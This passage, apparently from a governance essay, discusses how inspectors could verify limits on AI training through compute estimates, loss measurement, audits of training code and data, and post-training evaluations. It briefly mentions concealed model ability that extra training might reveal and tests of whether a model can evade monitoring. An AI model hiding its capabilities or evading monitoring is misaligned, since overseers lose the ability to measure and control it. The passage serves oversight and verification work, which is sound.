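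Inspectors can estimate a training run's compute from the model's size and the amount of training data. To measure the model's loss, they would need the base model and a test text the developer had not seen. They would also have to decide when pre-training ended because, as Kaplan warns, a developer could move some of the next-token training into the reinforcement-learning stage and improve the model after the measurement.

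Auditors would also have to look for manipulation. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite however capable it was. That trick would be easy to spot, but to catch subtler ones, auditors would read the training code and datasets and give the model some extra training to see whether hidden ability came back. Some cases would remain unclear. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once for good technical reasons, and its loss would no longer measure the same thing.

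Reading a company's code and data exposes the secrets that Daley expects governments and laboratories to protect. Even the numbers alone are sensitive, and Pachocki wrote that publishing them took some consideration because they show competitors where OpenAI stands. Inspectors of subcritical experiments would face the same problem, and the remedy is similar: a trusted test that shows only whether the result is within the limit.

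Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measurements of the finished model: a combined capability score, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much it speeds up AI research. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies and test unreleased models, an arrangement Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to accept. Companies would also wait some days before using a new model to help build the next one. These measures would catch the gains from reinforcement learning. But *general capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that nobody has a sound scale for general ability like the one physicists have for temperature, and that benchmark scores partly reflect what developers trained their models to do.

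A score for the finished model also comes late. Daley argues that a regime which detects a banned system only after someone has trained and copied it provides information but no warning. Loss is better in this respect, because inspectors could follow it during the run and stop the training as it neared the limit. But a developer training in secret would not report its loss, so governments would still have to find the run through its chips and electricity use.
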